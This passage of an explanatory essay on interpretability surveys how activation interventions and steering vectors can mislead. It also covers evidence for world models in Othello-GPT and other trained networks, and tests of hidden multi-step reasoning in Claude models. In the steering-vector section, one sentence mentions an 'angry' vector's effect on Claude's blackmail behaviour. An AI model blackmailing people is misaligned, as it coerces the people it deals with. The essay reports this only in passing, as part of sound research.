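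They call this a parasite feature. Unlike the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' account, the direction that controls the verb is active on ordinary text, so checking for dormant directions wouldn't reveal the problem. They found parasite features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations. Their example suggests testing whether a method can also "find" a rule that the model plainly doesn't follow. If it can, its success with a plausible rule is weak evidence that the model follows that rule.

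### Activations the model never produces

Swapping part of one natural activation into another can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the activations for a concept fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre.

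In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods moved language models' activations away from their normal distribution: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS.

Some departures from the model's normal activations are harmless. If later layers don't use a direction, changing the activations along it can't affect the answer. If they depend only on whether a number is positive or negative, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect. Other departures switch on parts of the network that are normally inactive, and Grant and colleagues call these pernicious.

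They illustrate this with a small network that answers A if any of its three hidden units is active, and B otherwise. There are two natural inputs of each kind. The researchers add the average difference between the A and B activations to each B input, as one would in ordinary steering:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
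| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions give the expected answer, but in case 1 the answer comes from unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the vector had activated the network's normal way of detecting A.

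An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a context input to the network. After the intervention, a context value normally too small to affect the answer changed it from A to C, an effect that a test in a single context would have missed.

One remedy is to keep altered activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS's training objective that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, directions trained this way also worked better on new kinds of data.

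An activation can be close to natural ones and still be unnatural, as their own small network shows. Averaging the natural activations for the two A inputs gives a point where none of the three units is active, so the network outputs B. The weekday ring raised the same concern, because a point between two natural activations may be unnatural there too.

Whether a departure from normal activations matters also depends on the claim. Someone explaining the model's normal computation needs to know which units produce the effect, but someone trying to stop a harmful behaviour may not, provided that the intervention works in every context that matters. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far activations depart from normal and repeating interventions in different contexts, but they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

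### One vector, four behaviours

If a vector stands for a concept, adding more of it should strengthen that concept. Hewitt built a counterexample by training a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own strength, at which adding the vector steers the model towards that task and not the others.

Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer a model well for a different task. Their sum steers it for a third task, unrelated to either. If the effects of vectors always added, the sum would have steered the model for both original tasks.

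An obvious objection is that nobody would find such vectors without searching for them. Hewitt used gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step until it has the desired effects, and a space with thousands of dimensions contains many candidates. On this view, the results show what an optimiser can exploit, but they are not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis for the directions that models actually use.

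Hewitt disagrees that other vectors are more natural than trained ones. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also odd, and trained vectors steer better while damaging the text less. Hewitt accepts that some definition of "natural" may exclude the counterexamples, but challenges anyone who relies on the distinction to provide one.

Milder versions of the problem occur with vectors that nobody trained to cause it. For example, the effect of Claude's "angry" vector on blackmail reversed as the vector's strength increased. Such cases support Hewitt's advice to test an intervention's effects thoroughly instead of assuming that they grow or combine in a simple way.

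The experiments don't show how often ordinary concept vectors fail like this. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, at least in some contexts. But a vector that steers a model toward negative sentiment at one strength may have an unrelated effect at another, so success at a single strength doesn't establish what the vector represents.

### Where a fact is and where one can change it

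Interventions can also mislead researchers about location. To find where a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, researchers can run it on "The Colosseum is in" and copy in activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in", one component at a time. If copying a component's activations changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that component seems to matter for recalling the fact, and it would be natural to edit its weights to change the fact permanently.

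Makelov and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Hase and others, which found that facts could also be edited in weights where tracing showed no sign of them. The place where tracing shows the strongest sign of a fact is therefore not necessarily the best place to edit it.

One possible explanation is that an edit can change the answer by opening a dormant pathway, one that the model didn't use for the original fact. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction in an MLP, which can open such a pathway, is approximately equivalent to a small edit of the MLP's weights. This might also help explain why editing one fact often leaves a model's answers about related facts unchanged. If the original knowledge is still in place, an edited model may output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still give directions to it from the Louvre.

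The tracing and editing results can both be right, because tracing tests which components can pass on the information that a normal prompt produces, while editing tests where a change is enough to alter the answer. Someone who only needs to correct a fact can choose the place where editing works best.

### What a convincing study would include

Suppose researchers claim that a model works out how many legs the web-spinning animal has by first computing "spider". Their evidence is that swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Several further tests would make this much more convincing:

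| Test | What the researchers would do |
|---|---|
| New cases | Choose the layer and direction using some animals and wordings, then test them on others |
| Whole activation | Copy the whole activation from an ant prompt at the same place and report both effects |
| False rule | Use the same method to look for a rule the model doesn't follow, such as one linking an animal's legs to the first letter of its name |
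| Untrained network | Repeat the search on the same network with random weights |
| Random directions | Make changes of the same size in random directions |
| Other answers | Check that answers about the animal's wings also change, while answers about other things in the prompt don't |
| Normal range | Compare the altered activation with those from real ant prompts, and look for neurons that only the intervention switches on |
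| Strength and context | Vary the strength of the change and the surrounding text |
| Removal | Remove the direction on ordinary prompts and see whether the model gets more answers wrong |
| Mistakes | Find prompts where the model wrongly computes "ant" without any intervention, and check whether it answers 6 |

The last test is especially informative because it doesn't alter the model, so the activations are natural and nobody has trained a direction to produce the result. It still shows only a correlation, so it needs to accompany the swaps. Researchers who want a practical way to control a model need fewer of these tests, but they should also compare their method with simply prompting the model.

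Feucht and colleagues' study of month questions does well by these standards because they tested their probes on new kinds of question and their account explains some of the model's mistakes. But enlarging the number circles may have pushed the activations well outside the model's normal range.

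## Does the evidence show a model of the world?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives three conditions for representation, and a fuel gauge meets them all. Its needle carries information about the petrol level, the driver uses that information, and the needle can be wrong, for instance if it sticks at half full. A claim that a language model has a world model needs evidence for all three conditions, and a probe tests only the first.

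### A definition that researchers can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the network's input is a camera image, and its output is a set of signals to the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan:

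simple function of the activations = simple description of the world

Both sides of the definition have to be simple, or it would rule out almost nothing. A complicated enough function could compute the floor plan even if the network didn't represent it, just as the unrestricted mappings that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested could supply an algorithm that the network didn't have. In practice, "simple" usually means linear when applied to the activations and easy for a person to describe when applied to the world.

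They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the same thing from the input | Information that the data already display |
| Emergent | No equally simple function can read it from the output | Features that the task asks for, such as sentiment in a network trained to report sentiment |
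| Causal | The state of the world model predicts some aspect of the output | A map in a part of the activation that later layers ignore |

The first condition is hard to meet because, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out, a table of which words occur together already contains a rough linear model of geography and social structure. More work is therefore needed to show that the maps of places in language models are learned in this sense. Garg's floor lets us measure the same condition on a scale.

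By this definition, a world model can be very small. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network generated negative reviews when they fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count this neuron as a causal model of one aspect of the world, the reviewer's mood. They don't require that a world model predict the results of actions, which they leave for later work.

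They also don't infer a world model from good performance. A program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

### Othello without a board

The best-studied case is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to tell its current colour.

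Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and nothing in the input indicates that B4 is next to C4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and that copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

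They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more flexible probe was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, researchers adjusted its activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment over several layers because later layers partly restored the original board. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's top predictions. For example, if the board had ten legal moves, they took the top ten predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Errors averaged 2.68 per board without the adjustment and 0.12 with it.

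The researchers also tried boards that no legal game can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorising games can't explain this, because no legal game contains such a board. The experiment also avoids one weakness of distributed alignment search, which is that it trains a direction to produce the desired answer. The researchers adjusted activations only to change the probe's output, without optimising for the right legal moves.

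A simpler description of the board followed a year later. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. This explains why the linear probes had failed. Write a disc's owner as +1 for the player about to move and −1 for the opponent, and the player about to move as +1 for black and −1 for white. Then:

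colour = owner × player about to move

Multiplying the two numbers gives +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can add multiples of the numbers but can't multiply them together. With the new labels, the best linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% with the black and white labels.

Researchers could now edit the board by adding a vector. Pushing a square towards "mine" reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc by adding the "empty" vector reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Nanda and colleagues also found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting one of these directions made the model's predictions fit a board where that disc had not been flipped, though less exactly. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

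### The board if no disc were ever flipped

A probe can get many squares right without information about flips, because some discs keep their original colour and empty squares are easy to identify. In October 2026, Garg measured how much of a probe's success this explains. The floor is based on whether each square has been played, by whom and how long ago, which is equivalent to the board with no discs flipped. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

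| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Black, white or empty (flexible probe) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear black-and-white probe scores lower than a baseline that ignores flips, so its 74% is no evidence that the model tracks the game. The flexible probe's result is less impressive than its raw score suggests, although Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did. The mine-and-theirs probe scores well above the baseline, which shows that the activations encode the effects of flips in a simple form. A baseline that roughly estimated flips would score higher than one that ignores them, so how impressive the 92% is depends on the choice of baseline.

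The same study gives another hint that Othello-GPT tracks the game. A player with no legal move has to pass, but the list of moves doesn't mark passes. When one player passes, the other moves twice in a row, so counting moves isn't enough to work out whose turn it is. The model still predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time in these positions, compared with 99.94% overall.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models represented the board with very similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than a single network could give. It shows that these features aren't specific to one model design. But models trained on the same games could share the same shortcuts, and the study didn't include interventions.

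*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the original discovery to hearing something unseen call out legal moves in your board game, then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the exact state of the game. You would naturally conclude that the caller has been keeping track of the board and using it. The editing experiments give stronger evidence for this, because they are like swapping one seed and hearing the calls change.

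Othello-GPT therefore fits the definition well. Its board representation is learned, because it contains much more than simple summaries of the moves do, and it is causal. It also seems emergent, because a list of legal moves doesn't determine the colours of many discs. The editing experiments are relevant to the fuel-gauge condition that a representation can be wrong, because the edited activations misrepresent the real game and the model chooses its moves according to them. Mistakes the model makes without editing would be better evidence if its illegal moves turned out to be legal on the board it had wrongly computed.

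### Many small rules

The probes and edits don't show how Othello-GPT works out the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 should shift towards "theirs". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 already belongs to the other side. In those cases the model takes longer to settle on the right colours, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

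The researchers found similar rules for choosing moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs make a move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the far end. For about 75% of these patterns, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detected either the pattern or a small group of patterns allowing the same move. Switching off pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average. Switching off those in the last layer raised it by 15%, so those neurons suppress the move. The researchers think this suppression helps spread the probability evenly over all legal moves, as the random training games require.

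Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model uses a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only a "bag of independent heuristics". This would explain why the model, despite its 25 million parameters, still makes a few mistakes that a short program wouldn't.

Several readers replied that even a good algorithm would look like a collection of local checks inside a network like Othello-GPT. The obvious way to find the board is to replay the game, but that can take 60 steps and the model has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it computed at the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer and the early layers at the next move can't access it. The model therefore has to do many rough checks in parallel and combine them. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also looks like a long series of local checks if you watch the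 processor instead of reading the code.

One reply suggested telling the two apart by asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* studies candidate rules of this sort. Each one applies when a given number of discs in a given direction need flipping before the line reaches a disc of the other colour. The model's rules amount to an algorithm, written out once for every square and direction, if they are copies of one such template rather than hundreds of unrelated exceptions.

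The small rules are also compatible with a world model. The neurons that choose moves respond to arrangements of "mine" and "yours", so they depend on the board that the earlier rules build. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also describes the model as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves.

Late in the game, the order of these steps is a more serious problem, because the model's top predictions are sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the first one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues found that this happened from about the thirtieth move on, and more often towards the end. When few squares are empty, the model may need only a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has the right neighbours. Yet editing the model's internal board in late positions still worked, with an average of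 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use the board and some shortcuts at the same time.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves is low early in the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. They also found that after an illegal move, the activation tends to change less than usual from one move to the next. A score based on this ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the features of one kind of sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. So the activations carry some trace of broken rules, but Cao and colleagues haven't tested whether the model uses it.

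A single game can't show whether a network follows the rules or has learned what usually happens. *MetaOthello* (2026) offers a way to separate these two possibilities by defining a family of games on the same board, each with its own starting position, rule for legal moves and rule for updating the board. The same sequence of moves can lead to different boards in different games, so a network trained on several of them has to identify which game is being played before it can compute the board.

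### Two routes to the same corner

Probes test whether a model contains information about the current state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, instead tested whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. They say that a model has recovered a world if it can produce exactly the sequences that are valid there. The lookup table for noughts and crosses would meet that standard.

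A high rate of valid predictions isn't enough to show that a language model has a model of the world. Suppose a version of Connect Four had seven columns and 1,000 rows, and the players just filled the board. A model that picked columns at random would use no information about the position, but more than 99% of its moves would be valid because columns would rarely be full.

They therefore check whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. If two taxis are at the same corner and heading to the same destination, the same turns should be possible for both, regardless of how they got there. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections, using either shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, or random walks. They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and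 the other on tournament games.

| Training data | Valid next moves | Probe accuracy | Same continuations from the same state | Valid to the end with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, tournament games | 95% | 91% | 0% | 5% |
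| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

(The first two figures for Othello come from Li, Hopkins and colleagues. The probes had to name the exact intersection in Manhattan but only the contents of one square at a time in Othello.)

In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with other valid ones. Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced, the model almost always produced an impossible turn later.

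The test of whether two sequences allow the same continuations is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations of one sequence, and the model failed if it rejected even a single turn after the other sequence. If each continuation had 50 turns, the model would have to accept all 1,500 to pass, and a model that was inconsistent on only one turn in 2,000 would fail about half the time. The random-walk model's score of 50% could therefore come from rare mistakes.

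Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from that model's routes. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. They then built a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes aren't just random slips. But the same model still finished 97% of its routes correctly when half of its turns were replaced, so an incoherent map can be good enough for navigation.

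The two Othello models are the most useful comparison, because they have the same design and play the same game. The tournament model learned from far fewer games, about 112,000, mostly covering positions that good players reach. A probe can read its board fairly well, yet in nearly every test it treated two routes to the same board differently. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since the order of moves may reveal something about the players and therefore about their next move, but that doesn't explain the illegal moves it makes after a detour. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can predict legal moves and have a board that a probe can read while mostly relying on patterns in familiar games.

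The tournament model suggests that high probe accuracy doesn't prove a model has a world model, but the random-game model suggests that training on next-token prediction can produce one. Varied training data seem to matter a great deal, although the random datasets were also much larger in both Manhattan and Othello.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also track the state of a system correctly without having found the law behind it. Kepler described the shape of planets' orbits, and Newton later explained them by a force:

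force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant, so doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others trained a model to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force at each point on an orbit. If the model had already organised orbits by Newton's law, it should have generalised correctly from the few examples. Instead, the formula that best fitted the forces it produced made no physical sense.

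The researchers call this an inductive bias probe because it tests which assumptions shape a model's predictions when it has little data. Its advantage over ordinary probes is that it tests how the model generalises, not just what information can be read from it. But the further training changes the model, and a model might contain information about forces without using it for the new task.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted even in a GPT-2-sized transformer trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits, and that nobody had explained why. The paper uses "world model" to mean the simple mechanism that determines why things happen. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only that a network represent the current state in a simple form. A network that tracks a planet's position but not the force on it could therefore have a world model by their definition but not by the paper's.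 The Othello experiments also mostly concern the current state, in this case the board, although the directions for flipped discs show that the network also represents how the state changes.

### Stories and edited facts

Nobody has a complete list of the states and rules for most of the domains that language models deal with. In 2021, Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas studied language models they had trained further on short texts about a limited set of objects and actions. They found that the activations encoded the state that resulted from the actions, such as what a container held at the end. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say the evidence is well above chance but far from perfect. They call such a representation a local world model because it applies only to texts of that kind, and they suspect that local models are the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

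Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about seating three people in three seats to test whether eight ordinary language models were coherent. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave the models two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked which further statements could be true. GPT-4 gave consistent answers in 21% of cases, and the other models in 8% to 53%. One inconsistent answer was enough to fail a case, so these figures are lower than the share of individual questions the models answered consistently. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how consistent today's models are.

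Interventions can test coherence more directly, because a change to one part of a world should also change whatever depends on it. In the story about Ana's keys, if an intervention on the activations moves the keys back to the kitchen, the model's answer about where they are should change. Its answers should also reflect that Ana has to go inside before she can drive off, but its answer about the colour of the car should stay the same. Researchers often call these dependent changes ripple effects.

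The Othello edits already pass a test of this kind. Changing one disc can make several moves legal or illegal at once, and the model's predictions usually changed to match. Swapping "spider" for "ant" is a much weaker test because it involves a single answer, the number of legs. A model could link "ant" directly to "six legs" without representing an animal that has other properties too.

Editing a fact in a model's weights is a less clear test. If a model still places the Eiffel Tower in France after an edit moves it to Rome, the model may store facts separately without connecting them, or the edit may have activated a dormant pathway and left the original knowledge in place. An edit that doesn't spread to related facts is therefore weak evidence against a world model. It is much better evidence for one if an edit changes many consequences that the researchers never trained and leaves unrelated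 facts alone.

A model may fail to use a map even when it has clearly built one. The models that Lepori and colleagues tested formed grids but mostly failed to use them. Worked examples helped in later experiments, so whether a model has a usable map can depend on the prompt.

### When association becomes a model

The association reading explains the Othello results well. Each small rule links a few moves to the likely colour of a square, much as text links "December" to "ski". Random games contain so many different positions that a short list of links can't cover them, so training keeps adding and correcting links until together they reproduce the board. Tournament games are less varied, so the network learns only links that work for familiar games. Ordinary writing resembles tournament games in this respect, because people write for a purpose and return to the same subjects. On this reading,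 we should expect language models to have useful partial models of the world and few complete ones.

Supporters of world models can accept most of this explanation. It describes how a network learns to represent a board, and that representation still does what a world model should do, whatever the network built it from. They can also reply that language models learn from text much more varied than any collection of tournament games, so the comparison may underrate language models.

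This makes the difference look like one of degree. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for it by accepting approximate world models, which explain part of a network's behaviour and leave the rest to rules of thumb. The readings still predict different results:

| Test | Structured association | A world model | A partial or local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence: two texts describe the same situation in different ways | Answers depend on how familiar each description is | Answers agree | Answers agree in well-covered domains |
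| Transfer: the situation takes an unfamiliar turn | Performance falls quickly as the text becomes less familiar | Performance stays high | Performance depends on the domain |
| Edits: researchers change one part of the represented state | The change affects answers commonly linked to the new value | All the consequences change, and unrelated answers don't | Some of the consequences change |

The random-game version of Othello-GPT fits the middle column on all three tests, except for the shortcuts it uses late in the game. The tournament version fits the association column on the first two tests, although its activations represent the board fairly accurately. The Manhattan model trained on random walks falls in between, because it handles detours but often treats two routes to the same corner differently.

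Researchers could run all three tests on a language model using one story. They would write several versions in which Ana's keys end up in the same place by different routes, some of them unusual, and check that the model gives the same answers to each. They would then edit the activations to change where the model represents the keys as being, and ask about things the story never mentions, such as whether a thief who breaks into the car could drive it away. Static word embeddings and a list of the places named in the story would serve as baselines.

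## Does the evidence show reasoning?

Language models of late 2026 can solve hard problems, including proving theorems that had been open for decades. Their answers often don't show how they reached them, because the output can be the same whether a model computes an intermediate result or recalls the whole answer. On hard problems, models write out much of their working, and anyone can read it. Clusters and interventions help researchers study the steps a model doesn't write out, which happen in the layers between reading a question and producing the next word.

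### Why a cluster can't show reasoning

A tight cluster of vectors for Dallas, Texas and Austin doesn't show how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, because the cluster would look the same whichever method the model used. The model might identify Texas first and then retrieve its capital. It might go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two names often appear together. Or it might combine "Texan" with "capital city" and get Austin in one step.

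A cluster shows which concepts a model represents similarly, but not the sequence of steps that reasoning requires. The cosine similarity between two concepts is the same in either order, so it can't show which one led to the other. To find reasoning, researchers have to look for an intermediate result that appears in the network before the answer, and check that changing it changes the answer.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

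In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The researchers trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's MLPs. They then traced how its features influenced one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut to the answer alongside the two-step route.

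The second network only approximates Claude, so the researchers checked the result by changing the same features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. For the main test, they first replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the features that stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

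If the model had only linked Dallas directly to Austin, replacing Texas should have made no difference. But the swap might also have supplied the answer ready-made, if the California features contained a trace of "Sacramento". Asking several questions after the same swap can separate these explanations:

| Question, after replacing Texas with California | Direct association | The swap supplies "Sacramento" | Two steps |
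|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Austin | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Largest city in the state containing Dallas | Houston | Sacramento | Los Angeles |
| Postal code of the state containing Dallas | TX | Sacramento | CA |

The swap also has to work for many cities and states, because researchers can usually find one example that fits. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Their study therefore shows that a model can take two steps without writing them out, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

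### When hidden steps fail

A model can find an intermediate result like Texas, which researchers call a bridge entity, without getting any further. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes a study in which Llama-2 models reliably recalled the bridge but often failed to use it for the next step. In another study, errors often occurred because the signal for the bridge was so strong in the late layers that it outweighed the correct answer. A model with this problem might say "Texas" when asked for the capital. A probe could find Texas in the activations in both cases, so its presence alone doesn't show that the model completed the chain.

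The number of layers also limits how many silent steps a model can take, because each step has to finish before the next can use its result. If a model looks up capitals in layers 15 to 20 but doesn't identify Texas until layer 22, it is too late to look up the capital of Texas. The survey reports that some multi-step tasks need a minimum number of layers.

Training also affects whether models learn to reason in steps. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning, but only if they have lots of training data* (2025) studied questions with up to four steps, such as who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of someone's instructor. At the last token before the answer, probes could identify every person in the chain, while guessing would be right 1% of the time. Shallower layers handled the earlier people and deeper layers the later ones, and the output depended on them.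 Models learned to do this only when they had a lot of training data.

A model may also skip the bridge without having memorised each answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes such questions as functions applied one after another:

capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin

According to the paper, it is unclear whether models apply the functions separately or learn the combination as a single function. People can also use a combination as a single function, as when they use "grandmother" without first thinking of a parent. A model that had learned "capital of the state containing" as one relation could answer correctly for many cities, and replacing Texas would not change its answers.

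### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, tests hidden steps on a larger scale. It is the source of the experiment in which swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs from 8 to 6. The researchers find such concepts with the Jacobian lens, which measures what a small change in an activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text:

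J = average of (change in the final-layer vector ÷ small change in the activation)

The average covers a thousand ordinary texts and every pair of an earlier and a later token. The lens multiplies an activation by J and converts the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

Averaging across texts separates what a direction generally means from what it does in one text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.9 in one text and 0.7 in another. A push in a second direction raises it by 0.9 in the first text and lowers it by 0.9 in the second. The averages are 0.8 and 0, so the lens links only the first direction to "spider".

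Each word in the vocabulary gets a vector in this way. The researchers use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these vectors. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the vectors are meaningfully active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. The J-space contains little of interest in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mostly reflects the next word. The paper compares the J-space in the layers between to a global workspace, an idea from a theory of consciousness in which many brain processes can use the same information. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

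### Swapping the bridge in many questions

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each one's vector an activation contains and exchange the amounts. If it contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", then:

new activation = old activation − 4 × spider + 4 × ant

The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers tried this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the bridge with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer matching the new bridge became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They hadn't trained the vectors to produce these answers, which avoids one way that learned directions can inflate effects.

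Another experiment tested whether the same swap works for different questions. Replacing France with China should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. These successes are much harder to explain by a ready-made answer contained in the vector, because the same vector had to produce several answers.

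A failed swap is weak evidence that the model reached the answer without intermediate steps. Swaps tended to fail when the lens had detected little of the original concept, and they worked worst for numbers. The model might represent small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens might have the wrong vectors for them.

A further experiment helps explain why clusters reveal so little about reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers averaged activations to build a vector for each bridge, much as other studies build concept vectors. They then split each vector into the part inside the J-space, which usually accounted for 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the bridge's J-space content at its original value, swapping the remainder worked in 6% of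 trials.

So most of a concept vector, and therefore most of what cosine similarity compares, may contribute little to this kind of reasoning.

### Could it still be one step?

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a simpler explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, which Anthropic invited. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine "French", from champagne, with "capital city". It would get Paris without first finding France. Suppose the vectors were built like this:

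France = French + country, and Paris = French + capital
China = Chinese + country, and Beijing = Chinese + capital

Swapping France for China would then add (Chinese − French) to the activation, changing French + capital to Chinese + capital, which gives Beijing. The swap would work even though the model had never computed France.

Swapping Paris for Beijing also adds (Chinese − French), so under this explanation the two swaps should work equally well at every layer. But in Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model finds the country first. Nanda therefore considers the one-step explanation unlikely.

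Nanda and two colleagues also replicated the paper's core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. For some of the prompts Nanda looked at in Qwen, swapping the bridge worked about as well as swapping the answer. The one-step explanation remains possible for those prompts, even if it fails for most of the prompts in Claude.

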